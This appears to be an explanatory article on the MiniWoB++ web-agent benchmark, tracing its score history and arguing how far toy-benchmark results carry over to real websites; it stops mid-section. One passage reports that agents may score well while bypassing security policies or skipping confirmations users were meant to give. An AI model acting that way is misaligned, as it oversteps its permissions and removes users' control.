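# Generalising web-agent results from MiniWoB++ and other toy benchmarks to real websites

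## What MiniWoB++ is and how its scores rose

MiniWoB++ is a collection of about a hundred small web pages on which researchers test web agents. A web agent is a program in which a language model (or, in older work, a neural network trained for the purpose) reads a web page and issues clicks and keystrokes to carry out an instruction. Programmers wrote the pages for the test, and none of them connects to a real service. The tasks include ticking certain checkboxes, forwarding a message in a mock inbox, and booking a flight from an invented list. The first version, MiniWoB, appeared in 2017 and the extended one in 2018. By 2023, agents that ran on language models scored above 90%, in some cases above the average for people who had tried the same kinds of task, and researchers cited such scores in papers as evidence about web automation in general.

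### How an agent works through a task

An agent works in a loop. The harness, the software around the model, gives the model an instruction and an observation of the current page. The model responds with an action, such as clicking a button or typing a string into a box. The harness carries out the action in a browser and sends back a new observation of the page. The loop stops when the page reaches an end state, such as after the agent presses "Submit", or when the agent reaches its step limit. A checker then determines whether the agent carried out the instruction.

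Agents differ in how they observe a page. Many read the Document Object Model, or DOM, the tree of elements that a browser builds from the page's HTML. For example, a panel might contain a form, which contains two fields and a button. The harness usually passes the DOM to a language model as HTML text. Other agents read the accessibility tree, a shorter description for screen readers that keeps each element's role and name ("button, Submit") and drops most of the markup. Others use a screenshot, and some use a combination of these inputs.

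Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, put the loop into symbols. Let *s*ₜ be the page at step *t*, *g* the instruction, and *c* the prompt, including any worked examples in it. The agent π chooses an action from these and from its own earlier actions:

*a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁, *c*, *g*)

The page then changes by a fixed rule, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and at the end a reward function *r* returns 1 if the instruction is satisfied and 0 otherwise. We assume here that *T* is deterministic, so the same click on the same page always has the same effect, and that somebody has written an indisputable rule for success, which is *r*. Both assumptions are easy to accept for a page simple enough for one programmer to write in an afternoon.

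A MiniWoB++ task called *terminal* shows the loop at work. Zheng, Wang and An (2023), in *Synapse*, print the page for one episode of it, and the run goes like this:

1. The instruction is to delete a file with a certain extension, for instance .png. The page shows a mock command line with a welcome message, the date of the last login and a prompt. No file names are visible yet.
2. The agent types the command that lists files and presses Enter.
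3. The page prints the file names, and the harness sends the agent the new HTML.
4. The agent picks out the name with the right extension, types the delete command with that name after it, and presses Enter.
5. The page's own script checks which file has gone, ends the episode and issues the reward.

The fourth step depends on what appears after the second, so the agent has to look at the page again halfway through. Many computer tasks do not require a second look. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent can often write out a whole series of actions after looking at the page once, and their system gains a good deal by doing so.

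### MiniWoB as the first of three stages

The benchmark began as the easiest part of a larger project. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) wanted to apply reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, to tasks closer to ordinary life than video games. Websites were attractive because people had already built them for their own purposes. But real pages change, so nobody can repeat an experiment on them exactly, and they have no built-in score to show when an agent has succeeded. Shi and colleagues approached the web in three stages.

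MiniWoB, the first, avoided both problems by not using real sites. It had 100 tasks, each on a page 160 pixels wide and 210 high, the size of an Atari game's screen. The average page took 112 lines of code. A strip at the top shows the instruction. The page's script generates a new instruction for each episode by filling in names, words or numbers at random, and it also computes the reward. An agent therefore cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of clicks, though it can learn the template behind the instructions.

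In FormWoB, the second stage, the agent had to fill in a flight search on recorded copies of airline websites. For QAWoB, the third, crowdworkers wrote questions that could be answered on real websites and demonstrated how to find the answers with keyboard and mouse. Shi and colleagues saved the network traffic from real sites and replayed it offline so that every agent gets the same site, but each copy contains only what somebody's browser fetched during the recording.

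The first results were modest. For MiniWoB, the team collected 17 hours of human demonstrations, but agents trained only to imitate them solved just 5% more tasks than an agent acting at random, according to a later account by the DeepMind group whose system is discussed below. On the Alaska Airlines form from the second stage, the best agent earned an average reward of 0.57 after about 80 demonstrations, with partial credit for a partly correct form. For the whole platform, including QAWoB, Shi and colleagues reported only that agents trained by imitation and reinforcement could complete "a range of" the tasks. Later researchers mostly used MiniWoB, the warm-up stage, and it became the standard benchmark.

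### What MiniWoB++ added

A year later, *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) added tasks with difficulties that the originals lacked. Some need more steps, and some use a synonym of the word on the page, so matching strings is no longer enough. Others shuffle the order of the fields or change the layout between episodes. For one task, annotators paraphrased the goals in ordinary language, so that "Forward Bob's message to Alice" became, for example, "Email Alice the email I got from Bob". The test used wordings that the agent had not seen in training.

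Liu and colleagues compared two ways of training the same network from a handful of demonstrations per task. In the first, the network imitated the demonstrations and then improved by trial and error. In the second, which they call workflow-guided exploration, the demonstrations only narrowed down what the agent tried. From one demonstration of forwarding an email, the method derives a loose sequence of steps (click a title, click "Forward", type an address, click "Send"), and the agent explores actions that fit those steps. Each episode earned +1 for success and −1 otherwise, and the success rate is the share that earned +1.

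| New task | What it adds | Steps in the longest goal | Imitation, then trial and error | Workflow-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click-checkboxes-large | 5 to 12 boxes to tick | 13 | 0% | 84% |
| click-checkboxes-soft | synonyms of the labels | 7 | 51% | 94% |
| click-checkboxes-transfer | training examples with at most 3 boxes | 7 | 64% | 64% |
| multi-ordering | fields in varying order | 4 | 5% | 100% |
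| multi-layout | varying page layout | 4 | 99% | 100% |
| social-media-all | act on every matching post | 12 | 1% | 0% |
| social-media-some | act on a given number of posts | 12 | 2% | 42% |
| email-inbox-nl | goal in ordinary language | 4 | 28% | 93% |

The score in the first row is zero because every demonstration ended with a click on "Submit", so the imitating agent learned to click it before it had ticked all the boxes. With the better method, the agent already scored above 90% on half of the new tasks in the paper that introduced them. Its two lowest scores were on the social-media tasks, which take up to 12 steps. Length alone does not explain these scores, since the agent reached 84% on the checkbox task with 13 steps.

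Strictly speaking, MiniWoB++ was the name of these additions only. Later papers use it for the old and new tasks together, though some still call the whole suite MiniWoB. The fullest early count of the combined suite was 104 tasks.

### How the scores rose

For some years, results were scattered across studies. The best results published for each task up to 2019 average 64.6% over the 88 tasks with any reported result.

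The jump in scores came from data. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, had 77 paid participants record more than 2.4 million demonstrations of all 104 tasks, about 6,300 hours of work. They trained a network called CC-Net on these demonstrations, combining imitation and reinforcement learning, and it averaged 93.5%, the same as the participants. Imitation alone reached 30.5%. Using a thousandth of the demonstrations, roughly six hours' worth, gave no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone. One network trained on all the tasks also learned much faster than separate networks trained on one task each. Humphreys and colleagues interpreted this as transfer between tasks, and it is, but only between pages of one small family.

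The human average needs careful interpretation because all later results have been measured against it. It includes a task with moving targets on which people succeeded 18% of the time, most likely because of network lag, and a command-line task for which most participants needed training. CC-Net scored zero on that command-line task and on a memory game whose flashes it often missed because it looked at the screen only about twice a second. Its average matches the human one even though their scores on individual tasks differ, and "human-level" on MiniWoB++ means level with crowdworkers whose scores were probably lowered by lag.

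Language models scored lower at first. WebN-T5, fine-tuned on 12,000 demonstrations, averaged 48.4% on 56 tasks. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, then prompted a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, with two or three demonstrations and no fine-tuning. In their method, RCI (for "recursively criticizes and improves"), the model drafts a plan, looks for faults in it and rewrites it. At each step, it then adjusts the next action to suit the current HTML, and finally the format that the harness accepts. RCI scored 90.6% with GPT-3.5 and 94.0% with GPT-4. Kim and colleagues note that their agent's job was harder in one respect, because it had to write the text it typed, while CC-Net picked text from a list that came with the task.

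*AdaPlanner* (2023) raised the average to 92.9%. Its agent writes the plan as a short Python program and rewrites the rest of the program when the page does not respond as expected. Its scores varied by task, however. On *count-shape*, where the agent counts figures of a given kind, it scored 50% and RCI 40%, while the agent that Liu and colleagues trained in 2018 scored 76%. The prompted models now had respectable scores on nearly every task without task-specific training, but they were still worse than older systems on some tasks.

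Synapse came a month later. It cuts the HTML down to the relevant parts, shows the model complete example runs instead of single steps, and retrieves the stored examples most similar to the current task. The first version of the paper reports 98.5% over 63 tasks, and the final version reports 99.2% over 64.

| System | How it learned | Average success | Tasks in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier results combined | various | 64.6% | 88 |
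| CC-Net | 2.4 million demonstrations, plus reinforcement learning | 93.5% | 104 |
| WebN-T5 | fine-tuning on 12,000 demonstrations | 48.4% | 56 |
| RCI (GPT-3.5) | a few examples in the prompt | 90.6% | 54 |
| AdaPlanner | a few examples in the prompt | 92.9% | 53 |
| Synapse, final version | a few examples in the prompt | 99.2% | 64 |
| People | some practice | 93.5% | 104 |

These averages cover different sets of tasks, as the last column shows. The 98.5% for Synapse is an average over 63 tasks and the 93.5% for people is an average over 104. Furuta and colleagues list both, along with several others, under the heading of 56 tasks, and the comparison often circulates in that form. The rise from 65% to well above 90% is too large for the different task sets to explain, but the order of the systems within the nineties doesn't mean much.

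Synapse's 99% average includes 16 tasks, out of 64, that had no examples of their own in its store. The agent still solved almost all of their episodes, which Zheng and colleagues present as generalisation to unseen tasks. However, several of the 16 closely resemble tasks that did have examples. The store held worked runs for one version of the email inbox, for instance, and three other versions counted as unseen. Furuta and colleagues reran the system and found that its prompts used seven kinds of reformulation, chosen task by task. They suggest that this tailoring could be the source of its lead. There was very little left to improve, and most of the remaining shortfall came from two tasks, noughts and crosses at 70% and *count-shape* at 90%.

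Fine-tuning, like prompting, raised scores. Furuta and colleagues fine-tuned a model of about three billion parameters and got 95.2% on the 56 tasks, mainly by adding demonstrations for tasks that had too few and then removing some of those for easy tasks.

### What researchers use it for now

MiniWoB++ scores are now so close to the maximum that researchers use the benchmark in supporting roles, such as training agents. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) divides the suite, by then 122 tasks, into 99 for training and 23 for testing, and also uses tasks in the business software ServiceNow. The held-out tasks can show whether an agent has learned more than the specific tasks it trained on. But they use the same kind of tiny pages, so they cannot show much about how the agent would perform on different kinds.

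*LifeMem* (2026), a study of how agents reuse past experience, pairs MiniWoB++ with Mind2Web, a set of human demonstrations recorded on real websites. It treats their difference in difficulty as an advantage because they form a natural curriculum, with MiniWoB++ as the easier part.

Other papers still use MiniWoB++ to report a score or to check quickly that a change has not hurt performance. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) adds small decision modules to a language model so that it can choose many clicks without generating text. When the modules decide about 30% of the steps, the agents score 53.1% on MiniWoB++ with a four-billion-parameter model and 55.4% with an eight-billion-parameter one. Both scores are within 0.2 points of the same agents without the modules. When the modules decide about two thirds of the steps, the agents lose 0.8 and 1.9 points respectively. A cheap, repeatable benchmark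 suits this kind of comparison. But the scores are far below those of the prompted agents of 2023, so the claim that language models have solved MiniWoB++ is true only of particular systems on particular sets of tasks.

None of these uses requires the small pages to resemble the web. Problems arise when people use the score to predict how an agent will perform on real sites. Humphreys and colleagues already leaned towards doing so when they wrote of "a formula for achieving competency beyond MiniWob++". Two terms from research methodology help distinguish the possible objections.

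External validity is the extent to which a result holds beyond the tasks, sites and conditions tested. A MiniWoB++ score has external validity for a claim about certain websites if agents that do well on the benchmark's small pages also do well on those websites.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. A MiniWoB++ score has construct validity if agents earn it by being good at using web pages, rather than by a shortcut that the benchmark's pages happen to allow.

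CC-Net gives an example of such a route. When Humphreys and colleagues removed its access to the DOM, its performance fell by 75%. Removing the image of the page hurt performance much less, even on tasks about shapes and lines, which one would expect an agent to solve visually. MiniWoB++ lists those shapes neatly in the DOM, so the agent could read what a person has to see. Humphreys and colleagues add that computer tasks in general would not provide this information.

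## Stating what a benchmark result is meant to predict

A MiniWoB++ score can be good evidence for one claim and worthless for another, so its external validity can only be judged against a particular claim. Anyone who wants to use the score therefore has to write down what they want to conclude from it. Suppose a team tries a new prompt and its agent scores 95%. Readers might draw any of four conclusions.

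| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on real sites | "The agent completes about 95% of everyday web tasks." | Results for every type of task that matters, the frequency of each type, and a reason to think success within a type is the same on real sites |
| Order of models | "Model A is a better web agent than model B." | Scores for the same models on the benchmark and on real sites |
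| Benefit of a method | "The new prompt makes agents more successful." | A comparison with and without the prompt, all else equal, and a reason to expect the gain on real pages |
| Fitness for one named deployment | "The agent can process refunds in our shop's back office." | Trials in that back office, under its rules and permissions |

A benchmark result can support one of these claims without supporting the others. A benchmark could overstate every agent's success rate on real sites by 40 percentage points and still rank the agents correctly. A prompt could improve an agent's performance on real sites even if nobody knows how often the agent succeeds there.

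Papers usually deal with the gap between benchmarks and real websites by listing limitations. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, criticise this habit across the sciences: "Researchers prefer therefore to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." They ask researchers to state what they call licensing assumptions instead, the conditions under which a result would carry over. A paper reporting a success rate can state these conditions briefly.

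### The target population

The target population is the set of tasks and websites that a claim is about, weighted by how often they occur. Its description needs to be specific enough that someone could count how often each kind of task occurs, as with "the requests our staff handled in supplier portals last quarter". "Everyday web tasks" is too vague, because nobody can say what share of them are hotel bookings.

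The weights can greatly change the overall success rate. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's web agent Operator on 535 tasks on live websites. It completed 68.6% of them, but its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. At those rates, someone who sends 90% of their tasks to Apple and 10% to Booking.com would see 93.5% success. With the proportions reversed, they would see 41.5%. The overall figure describes a user who spreads tasks almost evenly over the benchmark's 15 categories of site, which few people probably do.

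The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes two quantities that a single accuracy figure can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and it has wider error bars because the test contains only some of them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For MiniWoB++, however, the similar questions are more small synthetic pages, so no confidence interval computed from its episodes accounts for the difference between those pages and production websites.

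A claim also has to specify the agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a limit on the number of tokens (pieces of text) an agent may use. If the claim is about what the model can do, a limit that cuts its attempts short is a fault in the test. But if it is about one model in one harness with one budget, the limit is part of what is being tested, and it matters whether the real deployment will have the same limit. The paper therefore treats the line between internal and external validity as dependent on how the evaluator frames the evaluation.

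The last part of the prediction is a list of task types. In *NaviQATE*, Shahbandeh, Alian and colleagues (2024) built an agent for testing web applications and split each task into a functionality and its parameters. In "Find a black blazer for men with L size and add to wishlist", the functionality is adding a garment of a given size to a wishlist, and the parameters are blazer, men, L and black. A MiniWoB++ page draws new parameters for each episode but keeps the same functionality, so a thousand episodes of one task provide a lot of evidence about that task type but none about others. The list may have to distinguish between kinds of site as well as functionalities, because the NaviQATE agent completed every task on some websites and none on others.

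### Two conditions for carrying a score over

Let *f*ₖ be the share of the target population that belongs to task type *k*, and *s*ₖ the agent's success rate on that type on real sites. The real-world success rate *R* is then

*R* = Σₖ *f*ₖ × *s*ₖ

This is only arithmetic, and it holds for any agent. The difficulty is that a toy benchmark does not measure *s*ₖ. It measures *t*ₖ, the success rate on type *k* on the benchmark's own pages. An evaluator who puts *t*ₖ in place of *s*ₖ relies on two conditions:

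1. **Coverage.** Every type with a share above zero in the target population also appears in the benchmark.
2. **Equal success within a type.** For each type, *t*ₖ = *s*ₖ.

Pearl and Bareinboim use the same sum for a medical trial. Researchers in Los Angeles measure the effect of a treatment in each age group and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. They multiply the effect in each age group by that group's share of New York's population, then add up the results. Demographers have used this method, called standardisation, for about a century. It is valid only if the treatment has the same effect in each age group in New York as in Los Angeles.

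Statisticians have worked out the conditions most fully for clinical trials, and their results apply to web agents if tasks take the place of patients, agents the place of treatments, and completion the place of recovery. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) calls the coverage condition "positivity of trial participation". It requires that every pattern of relevant characteristics in the target population have some chance of appearing in the trial. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) gives the example of a target population at risk of obesity in which nobody has a body-mass index over 35. A trial in heavier patients cannot supply an estimate for that population, however many patients it enrolled.

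Dahabreh and colleagues call the second condition, exchangeability, "a strong and untestable assumption". It can't be tested with the trial's own data, and likewise no number of MiniWoB++ episodes can show that success there equals success elsewhere. But unlike a patient, the same agent can attempt tasks of the same type on both the benchmark and real websites, so evaluators can check the condition on a few types before relying on it for the rest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, reports that only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

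The second condition fails most easily when the types are poorly chosen. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that nobody has recorded age, and the researchers group people by language proficiency instead. Proficiency is correlated with age but has no effect on how anyone responds to the treatment. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, a New Yorker at a given level is younger than a Los Angeles resident at the same level and may respond differently. Reweighting by proficiency can then make the estimate worse. If the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles average is already correct for New York, and the adjustment introduces an error.

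Step count may be the web agent's version of language proficiency: it is easy to record and tends to track difficulty, but it isn't the same thing. The scores of Liu and colleagues' agent, for instance, did not simply fall as the number of steps rose. If length defines the type, a four-step task on a toy page and a four-step task on a travel site count as the same type, although the second may involve a date picker that has no counterpart on the first. It is safer to define types by whatever makes agents fail, as far as that is known. Finer types make equal success more plausible, but they also leave more types that the benchmark does not cover.

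### A worked example

In an invented example, 90% of a benchmark's tasks are short and 10% are long. The agent completes 95% of the short tasks and 50% of the long ones. In the target population, 30% of the tasks are short, 40% are long, and 30% are of a type the benchmark lacks, such as tasks that require logging in and confirming a code sent by email.

| Task type | Share of benchmark | Success on benchmark | Share of real tasks | Contribution to real success rate |
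|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 95% | 30% | 28.5 points |
| Long | 10% | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| Login and code | 0% | unknown | 30% | 0 to 30 points |
| **Total** | 100% | **90.5%** | 100% | **48.5% to 78.5%** |

The benchmark score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. For the real tasks, the weighted sum is 48.5% if the agent fails every login task and 78.5% if it completes them all, so the benchmark score is above the whole range. Running more episodes of the same benchmark would not narrow the range, because its width comes entirely from the login tasks, which the benchmark does not test.

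There are two ways to get a narrower answer without new tests, and *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) names both for trials that leave out part of the target population. One is to restrict the claim to short and long tasks, which make up 70% of the real mix. The estimate is then 48.5 / 70, or about 69%. The other is to add an assumption. If login tasks are at least as hard as long ones, the agent completes at most half of them, and the upper end of the range drops to 63.5%. Stating the assumption lets readers dispute it, which they can't do when given only the 90.5% figure.

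All of these figures still assume that the agent's success rate for each task type is the same on the benchmark and on real sites. If the agent completes 80% of short tasks and 30% of long ones on real sites, the range becomes 36% to 66%. The estimate also depends heavily on a small number of long tasks. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, only ten would be long, and those ten would now represent 40% of the real workload. The next section, on sampling, discusses how many tasks and sites an evaluator needs.

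### Model order, method benefit and deployment

A change in the mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking. If a second agent completes 85% of short tasks and 75% of long ones, it scores 84% on the benchmark, 6.5 points below the first agent. On the real mix, short and long tasks contribute 55.5 points to its success rate and 48.5 to the first agent's, so it leads by 7 points before login tasks are counted. The ranking reverses only because the weights change, since this example assumes that both agents behave the same way on real sites as on the benchmark.

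A claim about how models rank therefore needs its own check. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that someone about to deploy an agent should ask whether a ranking transfers, and cites rank correlations between six agent benchmarks that run from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 means the same order. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduces AutumnBench, a test of how well models learn the workings of small interactive environments, and compares its ranking of models with those from outside benchmarks. The correlation was 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 0.26 with a mathematics competition. The low figure is useful because, if the rankings had agreed equally well with every benchmark, AutumnBench might only have been picking out the models that are better in general. An equivalent check for web agents would compare how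 the same set of models rank on the toy tasks and on tasks on real sites.

The benefit of a method is a difference between two success rates, and it can carry over to real sites even when the rates themselves do not. Suppose that real sites lower success on every type of task by 30 points, with or without the new prompt. A success rate carried over from the benchmark would then be 30 points too high, but the estimated gain from the prompt would be correct. Dahabreh and colleagues prove more generally that, under a weaker form of the second condition, one can estimate the average effect of a treatment in the target population but not the average outcome under either treatment. Coverage still matters, and so do the weights if the gain varies by type.

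Even the weaker condition can fail for web agents. Synapse, which reached 99% on MiniWoB++, cuts the HTML down to its relevant parts. A page of about a hundred lines has little to cut, so this step could help much more on a large commercial page than a toy benchmark shows. A method that relies on toy pages being tidy would help less on real sites than the benchmark suggests. And once agents score 99%, further improvements can hardly raise the score. It is easier to defend the claim that a method helps at all than the claim that it adds a particular number of points.

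The most demanding claim is that an agent is fit for a named deployment, although this claim covers the fewest sites. An average over types counts a failed search and a refund paid to the wrong customer as equal failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* warns that one localised weakness can severely limit an agent's usefulness even as its benchmark scores rise, and that an agent may score well while bypassing security policies or skipping a confirmation the user was supposed to give. It adds that deployers naturally take a good score as a sign of readiness. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments of generative AI in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results were often not reliably useful. These cases are not a random sample, so they give no failure rate, but they show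 that inferring usefulness from a score has failed in practice.

Evidence for this claim has to come from the deployment itself or from a close copy with the same accounts, permissions and harness. The TEVV-Athlon framework that NIST (2026) announced in August is meant for such assessments. Organisations can adapt its structured method to judge the real-world effects of an AI system in their own application.

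### The case for simple controlled tests

None of this is a reason to give up toy benchmarks. Experimenters in other fields have long traded realism for control. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of experiments in which people choose between hypothetical options, cites the economist Schram's rule of thumb that internal validity may come first when testing a theory, while external validity may matter more when looking for regularities in the world. Internal validity means roughly that the experiment isolates the cause it is about.

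*NaviQATE* compares a new agent with an earlier one, WebCanvas, on 104 tasks on live websites. The new agent completed 44.23% and WebCanvas completed 38.46%, a difference of six tasks. But the new agent made its decisions with GPT-4o and WebCanvas ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini, so the gap may come from the method, the model or both. Shahbandeh and colleagues also ran their own agent without its planning and page-description steps, and success fell from 55% to 45%. That comparison isolates the effect of the method much better, but they ran it on only 20 tasks to save money, and the whole difference is two tasks.

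A toy benchmark makes it practical to run a controlled comparison thousands of times and to repeat it under the same conditions. Akkil and colleagues point out that results on live sites vary with the agent's location, the time of the run and changes on the server. An evaluator can always run the agent from the same country, but cannot stop the server from changing between runs. On a MiniWoB++ page, two versions of an agent can start from exactly the same state. When Humphreys and colleagues removed CC-Net's access to the DOM, they could attribute the drop in performance to that change alone because the pages had stayed the same.

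Toy benchmarks also allow experiments that would be impractical on real websites. An agent that learns by trial and error needs many failed attempts, and a real shop would not want thousands of abandoned orders. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

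These strengths mostly support the claim that a method is beneficial. A controlled test can establish that a prompt or a page format caused a gain on the pages tested, and the weaker form of the second condition gives that finding some chance of holding elsewhere. Control helps much less with a claim about how models rank, which a toy benchmark can support only after someone has shown that its ranking agrees with the ranking on real sites. It doesn't supply the missing task types or the real frequencies that a success rate depends on, and it removes many of the conditions that determine whether an agent is fit for a particular deployment.

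Low scores are a partial exception, because an agent that cannot tick the right boxes on an otherwise empty page will probably fail at the same job on a crowded one. A simple test can therefore rule out a weak candidate before a realistic trial. But the cause of the failure affects what it predicts. CC-Net scored zero on the memory game largely because it observed the screen too infrequently, which would hardly matter on an ordinary order form.

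## Checking how the tasks and websites were chosen

Whether a benchmark covers the target population depends on who picked its tasks and websites, and why. A convenience sample is a set of tasks or sites that researchers used because they were easy to obtain or run. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed drew only on readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 7.0% relied on random sampling alone. To illustrate the harm, they describe a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A language model's score on this exam does not predict how it copes with larger numbers, and testing it on more questions from the same exam would not reveal the problem.

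Convenience affects the choice of tasks and websites at three stages of web-agent research. First, a benchmark's makers pick its websites. Researchers then pick a benchmark, often one that earlier papers used and that needs no accounts or payments. Finally, they run the tasks that their harness supports. Each choice usually has a sensible reason, and nobody has a complete list of web tasks to sample from at random. But whatever makes a task easy to run may also make it easy for an agent to complete.

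### The tasks that MiniWoB++ papers leave out

When Liu and colleagues introduced MiniWoB++, they tested their agent on 40 of the 80 original MiniWoB tasks that were then public. The agent could only click on page elements and type strings taken from the instruction, so they kept the tasks that needed only those actions. Many of the others required more specialised reasoning, such as solving an algebra problem or finding the angle between two lines.

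Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *From Pixels to UI Actions*, tested an agent called Pix2Act on 59 of 104 tasks. Pix2Act sees only screenshots and acts through mouse and keyboard. It began by learning from the human demonstrations that Humphreys and colleagues had collected. A task qualified if Selenium, the team's browser-automation software, could perform the necessary actions and if the team could convert the recordings to its own format. Their appendix explains the omissions:

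| What was missing | Examples of omitted tasks |
|---|---|
| A way to follow moving elements in real time | chasing a circle, repeating a flashed sequence |
| Scrolling | booking a flight, using a search engine, finding posts in a feed |
| Copying text by highlighting and dragging it | logging in, forwarding an email, filling in a form with shuffled fields |
| Menus that open on hover, and standard drop-down lists | choosing from a menu, choosing from a list |
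| Enough usable recordings | clicking into a text box, setting a number with arrow buttons |

Other papers use different numbers of tasks. *AutoWebGLM* compares systems on 56, the same number as in several earlier comparisons, and *Interactive Evolution* uses 44. Furuta and colleagues give the usual range as 50 to 60. *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (2023) uses 43, leaving out tasks that need vision and tasks such as entering a date, for which the text interface gave the model too little control. *OpenHands* (2024), which describes a platform for building software agents, reports results on all 125 tasks in its version of the suite and compares them only with systems tested on the full set. That policy is the easiest to defend, but it excludes many published systems from the comparison.

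A task can also change while its name stays the same. Kim and colleagues limited six social-media and email tasks to between three and six posts or messages, so that the pages would be short enough for their language model to read. Inboxes on real sites are not shortened to fit a model.

The choice of tasks can decide which system looks better. *AutoWebGLM* (2024) compares its agent with an earlier one, HTML-T5-XL, task by task. On three tasks that involve picking a calendar date, AutoWebGLM succeeded every time and HTML-T5-XL averaged 57%. On the flight-booking task, AutoWebGLM scored 50% and HTML-T5-XL 99%. The Pix2Act selection omits the flight task and two of the three calendar tasks. *Interactive Evolution* (2024) kept the hardest calendar task even though every method in its comparison scored zero on it. Including that task lowers all the averages but gives a fairer picture.

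### Why leaving tasks out raises the score

Let *q* be the share of a benchmark's tasks that the harness supports, *a* the success rate on those tasks, and *b* the success rate the same agent and harness would have on the rest. The score on the full benchmark is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

A paper that reports only *a* therefore overstates the full score by (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*). The two scores match only if the agent does equally well on the skipped tasks, which is unlikely when the harness lacks an action those tasks require, because *b* is then close to zero.

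Shaw and colleagues say they chose their 59 tasks by feasibility alone, not by how well the model performed. This rules out cherry-picking, but the selection is still biased because an agent on a real website also has to work through its harness. Pix2Act averaged 96.2% on the 59 tasks. If the other 45 count as failures, its score on the full suite is 54.6%. Humphreys and colleagues used the same rule when they plotted earlier systems against their own, scoring every task without a reported result as zero.

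Zero is too low an estimate of what the model could do on the omitted tasks. Shaw and colleagues omitted the login task because the people in the recordings had copied text by dragging it, but an agent might have completed the task by typing. They omitted the task of clicking into a text box because of a quirk in how the recordings ended. If Pix2Act had scored 90% on the omitted tasks, its average across all the tasks would have been 93.5%. The published average is consistent with either score on the omitted tasks. The omissions matter more for a claim about production websites, because scrolling, hover menus and drop-down lists are common there and the 59 tasks provide little or no evidence about them.

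Humphreys and colleagues' CC-Net attempted all 104 tasks, so its results show how task selection affects a score when the agent stays the same. Shaw and colleagues recalculated CC-Net's average and the human average over their 59 tasks. The averages for the other 45 can be calculated from the 104-task and 59-task averages.

| | All 104 tasks | The 59 that Pix2Act ran | The other 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
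| CC-Net | 93.5% | 96.3% | about 90% |
| People | 93.5% | 94.3% | about 92% |

CC-Net's average score rises by 2.8 points from the selection of tasks alone. Most of the difference between its scores on the included and omitted tasks comes from two omitted tasks, the command-line task and the memory game, on which it scored zero. It averaged about 94% on the other 43 omitted tasks. The human average rises less, mainly because the selection leaves out the lag-affected task with moving targets. A difference of a few points is enough to change the ranking of systems that score in the nineties.

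Choosing tasks after seeing how the agent does on them is riskier. *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* omits the command-line task because, in a preliminary experiment, the model tended to use more sophisticated commands than the mock console accepts. This decision is defensible because a real console would accept those commands, so the failure is partly due to a flaw in the benchmark. But a researcher who looks for such flaws only where the agent fails will remove failures and keep lucky successes. Reporting the average with and without the task would let readers decide for themselves.

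Testing on a subset of tasks can also lower a score. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) studies how to pick a fraction of a benchmark's tasks that will expose an agent's failures. Its main method uses a language model to help select the tasks. When limited to 20% of the tasks, it found more failures than random selection on all ten benchmarks tested. This is useful for finding faults, but the raw success rate on tasks chosen because the agent is likely to fail them would understate its success rate on the full benchmark.

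### When a common subset is fair

A subset can still support a fair comparison of methods if every method is scored on the same tasks. *SeeClick* (2024), which presents an agent that works from screenshots, takes the task-by-task scores from earlier papers and averages them over the tasks that overlap with its own. Shaw and colleagues do the same when they compare Pix2Act with CC-Net, and find that Pix2Act scores 96.2% and CC-Net 96.3%. Using CC-Net's published score of 93.5% would have wrongly suggested that Pix2Act was ahead.

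The comparison covers only the 59 tasks that Pix2Act's harness could handle, although CC-Net could attempt the entire suite. The tie therefore suggests that Pix2Act chooses actions about as well as CC-Net on tasks both can attempt, which is impressive for an agent that never sees the DOM. It does not show that the two systems are equally useful, because CC-Net could also scroll. A common subset is fairest when neither system could attempt the omitted tasks, or when the researchers chose the tasks before running either system.

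### How the choice of benchmark affects the ranking

This problem is easy to see in research on automated web testing, where developers face the same choice of sites. Their programs explore a web application without instructions and try to run as much of its code, or trigger as many errors, as possible. The programs' scores are not comparable with those of web agents.

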